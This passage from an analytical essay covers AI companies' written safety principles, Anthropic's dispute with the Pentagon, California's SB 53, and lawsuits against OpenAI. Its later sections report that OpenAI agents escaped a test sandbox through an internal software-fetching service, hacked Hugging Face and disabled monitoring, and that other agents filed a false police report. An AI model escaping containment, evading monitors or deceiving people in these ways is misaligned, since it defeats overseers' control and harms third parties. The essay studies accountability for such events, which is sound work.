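Many of these supporters were probably more concerned about the government's power over contractors than about Claude, so the briefs are weak evidence of commercial benefit. The brief from rivals' employees may suggest that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit, but there are no public hiring figures to confirm it. I doubt the gains were large enough to make the refusal a shrewd business decision in February, when nobody knew how the courts would rule.

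### Why a costly refusal is better evidence

A refusal that puts billions of dollars at risk is much harder to fake than a published value. A company that cared only about revenue would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, particularly since the Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the prohibited things. Amodei could easily have used that assurance to justify giving way.

An earlier example from Anthropic is less informative than the Pentagon dispute, in which the company's limits conflicted with the US government's wishes. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That limit on customers was also costly, but it pleased the US government, and Anthropic could expect some benefit in return.

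The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about these two uses, but weaker evidence that the written text made them act. In the same negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its other written restrictions on military use, and two days before the refusal it had revised its safety policy to remove its general promise to pause. Since putting a rule in writing was not enough to save it, the two limits probably survived because Amodei and his colleagues thought they mattered most.

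The written limits still had an effect. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. Without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in the contracts, the Pentagon could have used Claude for either without asking, and Anthropic might never have found out. Because the contracts already included these limits, the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and Anthropic had to decide whether to agree.

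### Narrow limits and the war in Iran

Anthropic's limits were easier to defend because they were narrow. The company could tell the Pentagon that it accepted nearly every other use, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never hindered the military's work. A ban on all military use would have ended the relationship much earlier, and a vague promise to avoid harm would have given Amodei no clear point at which to refuse.

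Narrow limits are also easier for the customer to satisfy. Suppose Claude proposed 1,000 targets in a day and an officer spent ten seconds approving each one. The officer would finish in less than three hours. Under Amodei's definition, the weapons would not be fully autonomous because a person remained in the loop, even though ten seconds is too short to check much. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" in the contract terms might have a broader meaning, but Amodei's public explanation makes that reading harder to argue for.

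The war with Iran showed how much the limits allowed. American strikes began on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and newspapers reported that the military was using Claude in the campaign, including to help select targets. The military confirmed only that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

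Amodei evidently did not think this crossed the company's limits. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost so that troops would not lose important tools during "major combat operations." He added that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it had no role in operational decisions under them.

His position is consistent with the text. Helping people choose targets differs from choosing and attacking them without human involvement, and the limit on surveillance of Americans doesn't cover Iranians. But someone who had heard only that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons might be surprised that the military could use it to plan air strikes.

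### OpenAI's changing terms

OpenAI once had a much broader limit. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses. It then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to permit some national security work, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency. In 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had removed the old ban before it could interfere with that agreement, much as Google removed its weapons pledge before signing its own military AI deals.

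Hours after Hegseth said he would blacklist Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with its models for classified work. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but they may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

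OpenAI's weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of a certain drone, and no law or regulation required it, the clause would no longer prevent a model from directing that drone. Anthropic's limit would still have applied. This is probably why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's clause but not Anthropic's limit, although both companies said they opposed the same things.

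OpenAI may have the advantage in enforcement. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances, whereas Anthropic's limits had no technical protection. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. Settling the question would require knowing whether OpenAI's software has ever blocked a lawful request from the military, and what the Pentagon did next.

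## California's AI safety law and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Anthropic's limits on military use had legal force because they were terms of a contract. Most written AI principles are promises to the public, which has no contract to enforce. American courts have rarely held companies to such promises, but since 1 January 2026 a California law has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

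### Ethics codes in court

In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company found that he had broken its code of conduct, partly by filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued, arguing that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors about its chief executive's behavior by promoting the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017. It held that a code of ethics expresses aspirations, so an executive's breaking it does not make it a false statement. The judges also thought the opposite rule would be unworkable, because listed companies more or less have to publish a code, and investors could then sue for fraud after almost any misconduct.

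*Singh v. Cigna*, decided by another appeals court in 2019, involved wording closer to that of an AI safety framework. The health insurer Cigna had told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The regulator later found serious failures and temporarily barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers. The court still dismissed the investors' claim because it considered the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. By the same reasoning, investors would have little to sue over if an AI company wrote that it had processes for managing severe risks and those processes failed.

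Consumer-protection law is stricter about specific claims than vague ones. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without proper testing. If it had said only that it valued fairness, the FTC would have had no specific claim to challenge. News organisations reported in July 2023 that the FTC was also investigating whether OpenAI had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, including over data security and ChatGPT's false statements about real people. That investigation concerned a consumer product, not OpenAI's promises about catastrophic risk.

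### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally;
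- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance with the framework, although the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

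The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and it left most of the content to them. A company has to describe its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. Nothing in SB 53 requires a developer to pause or prohibits the release of any model. But if a company's framework promises a pause, failing to pause is a violation, even if nobody is hurt. This is a large change from the Hewlett-Packard case, in which the court treated breaking a code as having no legal consequences because it was only a code.

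The law also helps employees who see their company ignoring its framework. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. They can therefore turn to an outsider with the power to act, which the engineers who quoted a code of ethics to their managers usually could not do. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

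Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government. This exception could matter after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Google, for example, has agreed to adjust its safety settings when the Pentagon asks. If such an adjustment contradicted a company's framework, the company could argue that the contract took priority.

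### An expected fine and an early release

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could earn an extra $50 million in profit by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. If the attorney general has a one-in-five chance of proving a single violation, the expected fine is at most $200,000. Even if the developer were sure to pay the maximum fine of $1 million, it would lose only 2% of the extra profit.

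The result depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. A court might count one skipped test as one violation. If it instead counted every day that the untested model stayed on sale, a year's violations could cost $365 million. At the same odds, the expected fine would be $73 million, more than the developer would gain by skipping the test.

Enforcement can also harm a company in ways other than a fine. The attorney general can demand internal documents during an investigation, and an official finding that a company broke its safety rules would probably worry customers more than a critic's blog post would. These effects are hard to estimate, but for a company of this size they should matter more than a single $1 million penalty.

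### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, critics accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. In its technical report, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it activated the cybersecurity safeguards anyway.

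The Midas Project said those safeguards were incomplete because, in its reading, the framework also required protections against misalignment. These are measures to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. According to Fortune, the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra protections only if it had High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. Fortune also reported that OpenAI accepted that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify the wording in the report released with GPT-5.3-Codex.

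OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable, because a model that can find software flaws but loses track of its plans after a few minutes is less likely to deceive its developer successfully. The timing is less reassuring, because OpenAI explained the narrower meaning in the same document that announced the model it applied to. Anthropic had similarly narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4.

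SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Judges usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading, but they are also more reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI's. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI if it wrongly said it had complied, but the exemption doesn't cover the failure to comply. A court might also have to decide whether the clarification was really a material change to the framework, which OpenAI would have had to justify publicly.

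The Midas Project could not sue over any of these questions under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. But the disagreement returned in July after the Hugging Face break-in, when Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models used on a large scale inside the company. Those safeguards are meant to catch models that work against their developer's intentions, so the meaning of the disputed phrase mattered more in practice than it had seemed to in February.

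### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report to the state involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. That reason is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Even without the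 exclusion, the law would require a report of such deception only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its title page. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law lets the state act against dangers to the community as a whole, and local governments in California have used it against companies that sold lead paint. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the case could still involve it, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

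| What the state alleges | Legal basis it best fits | Does it depend on a written promise? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments, which was misleading | Unfair competition | Yes |
| OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies | Unfair competition, and evidence for the nuisance claim | Partly |
| OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet | Public nuisance | No |

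These are allegations, and OpenAI has had little time to answer them in court. The claim about misleading assurances comes closest to enforcing written principles directly. To win it, the state will need statements specific enough to be false. After the state sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, "We take misalignment seriously." Under the reasoning in the Hewlett-Packard case, that statement is probably too vague to count as misleading. A court could more easily check a statement that staff constantly supervise experimental models against what happened. The state alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

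OpenAI could reply that few people chose ChatGPT because of how the company isolates its unreleased models. That argument would be reasonable against a customer seeking a refund, but it is weaker against the state, which generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that any particular customer relied on it.

A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring an internal policy, but the policy becomes legally important if the company told people it was following it. The policy can also be evidence of what the company knew. If OpenAI had written that a test needed a certain safeguard and then run the test without it, the state could use that document, even if it was never public, to argue that the danger was foreseeable.

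The nuisance claim would exist even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court orders changes on this basis alone, the case will show that California can restrain a dangerous business, but little about whether written principles change what developers do.

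*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint also seeks civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law caps these at $2,500 per violation, much less than SB 53 does, but courts can count each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. If a million Californians received one, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion to set a lower figure, and a penalty of that size is very unlikely, but the Unfair Competition Law could cost a company with so many users more than SB 53.

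OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. The state disputes how open the company has been, alleging that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

### Other plaintiffs and other states

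The Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of non-profits including Public Citizen used the law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving several companies' agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs are asking for a court order, not penalties. If they can show standing, they will have got around the rule that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

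Other states have used consumer protection law to challenge a different set of safety claims. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes a June 2026 suit with ten counts, four alleging deceptive and unfair trade practices and one alleging fraudulent misrepresentation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. These cases are easier to connect to consumers than California's, because a parent may well have relied on a claim that a chatbot was safe for a teenager.

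The Next Web also noted that OpenAI was expected to file for a stock market listing. Once a company is listed, its shareholders can sue over its safety claims too, but the Hewlett-Packard and Cigna decisions would help the company defend vague claims.

### OpenAI's legal framework and its broader one

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two documents overlap but contain different commitments.

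| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disaster covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
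| Response to the most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy a model while its remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Models covered | Includes models still in development, if their abilities are Critical | Models released to outsiders, and some used internally |
| Who handles changes | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides | The legal department oversees the process, and board-level bodies see material changes |

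The legal document covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters, mainly because California and the EU require it to. It is weaker on what OpenAI will do about a dangerous model. Its top tier for cyberattacks closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, but OpenAI attached no explicit promise to halt development to it. The document says that a model *may* be approved for continued development if its risk is acceptable. This suggests that development should otherwise stop, but the wording would be much easier to defend in court than a promise to halt.

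OpenAI words other commitments just as cautiously. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule this out, but it doesn't promise to do so again. It says it "may" consult outside experts. It also calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement, even though loss of control is the risk that best describes what happened two months later.

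Some of the statements are specific enough to be challenged. For example, OpenAI lists among its security measures that it runs its models in sandboxes, meaning isolated environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default. In July the agents got out through an internal service for fetching software. OpenAI can say that the statement was true, since the restrictions existed and the agents found a flaw in them. A critic can reply that a reader would have understood the restrictions to work. A court can settle this dispute, which is much narrower than one about whether OpenAI cares about safety.

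Having two documents probably reduces OpenAI's legal risk under SB 53. If the company broke its promise to halt development of a Critical model, it could argue that the promise was never part of its official framework. It would still have to avoid making misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

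### The EU code of practice

The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework required by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to Meta anyway. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince regulators another way.

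The European Commission can fine the provider of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. At the same one-in-five odds, the expected fine could reach $60 million, more than the $50 million it would gain from an early release. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is smaller, but it is still much larger than the penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

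OpenAI seems to have noticed the difference in fines. In its framework, it promises a plan to correct any breach of the EU code it finds in its yearly review, but it makes no equivalent promise for California. That may only be because the code has more detailed requirements, which OpenAI would have to follow whatever the fines were.

### Stronger promises or thinner ones

The threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to keep a promise or to avoid making one, depending partly on how likely the company is to break it. Suppose that promising to monitor every training run would earn a developer trust worth $3 million. A careful developer expects to miss one run a year, and a careless one expects to miss ten. If each miss reliably cost $1 million, the careful developer would gain $2 million by promising and the careless one would lose $7 million. Only the careful developer would promise, so outsiders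 could treat the promise as evidence that a developer is careful.

Suppose the state catches only a fifth of the misses. The careful developer gains $2.8 million by promising and the careless one gains $1 million, so both promise. Liability therefore makes promises more informative only if somebody is likely to discover breaches. SB 53 does less about discovery than about publication, and it doesn't require an outside audit.

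The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Its official legal framework contains less than its voluntary one about stopping development, the issue that matters most. But the company did not withdraw the voluntary framework, and in November 2026, when the state was already investigating or suing it, OpenAI published some of its most precise rules so far, including the 35-second limit for cutting off a research model. A company mainly afraid of being quoted in court would not have given a number. OpenAI may have been more afraid of another escape, or it may have thought that exact rules would help persuade a judge that it had reformed.

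Liability may discourage developers from admitting problems more than it discourages them from making promises. Bonta's case uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed this. SB 53 counters this effect only where it requires disclosure, and even then developers send their incident reports to a state office that doesn't have to publish them.
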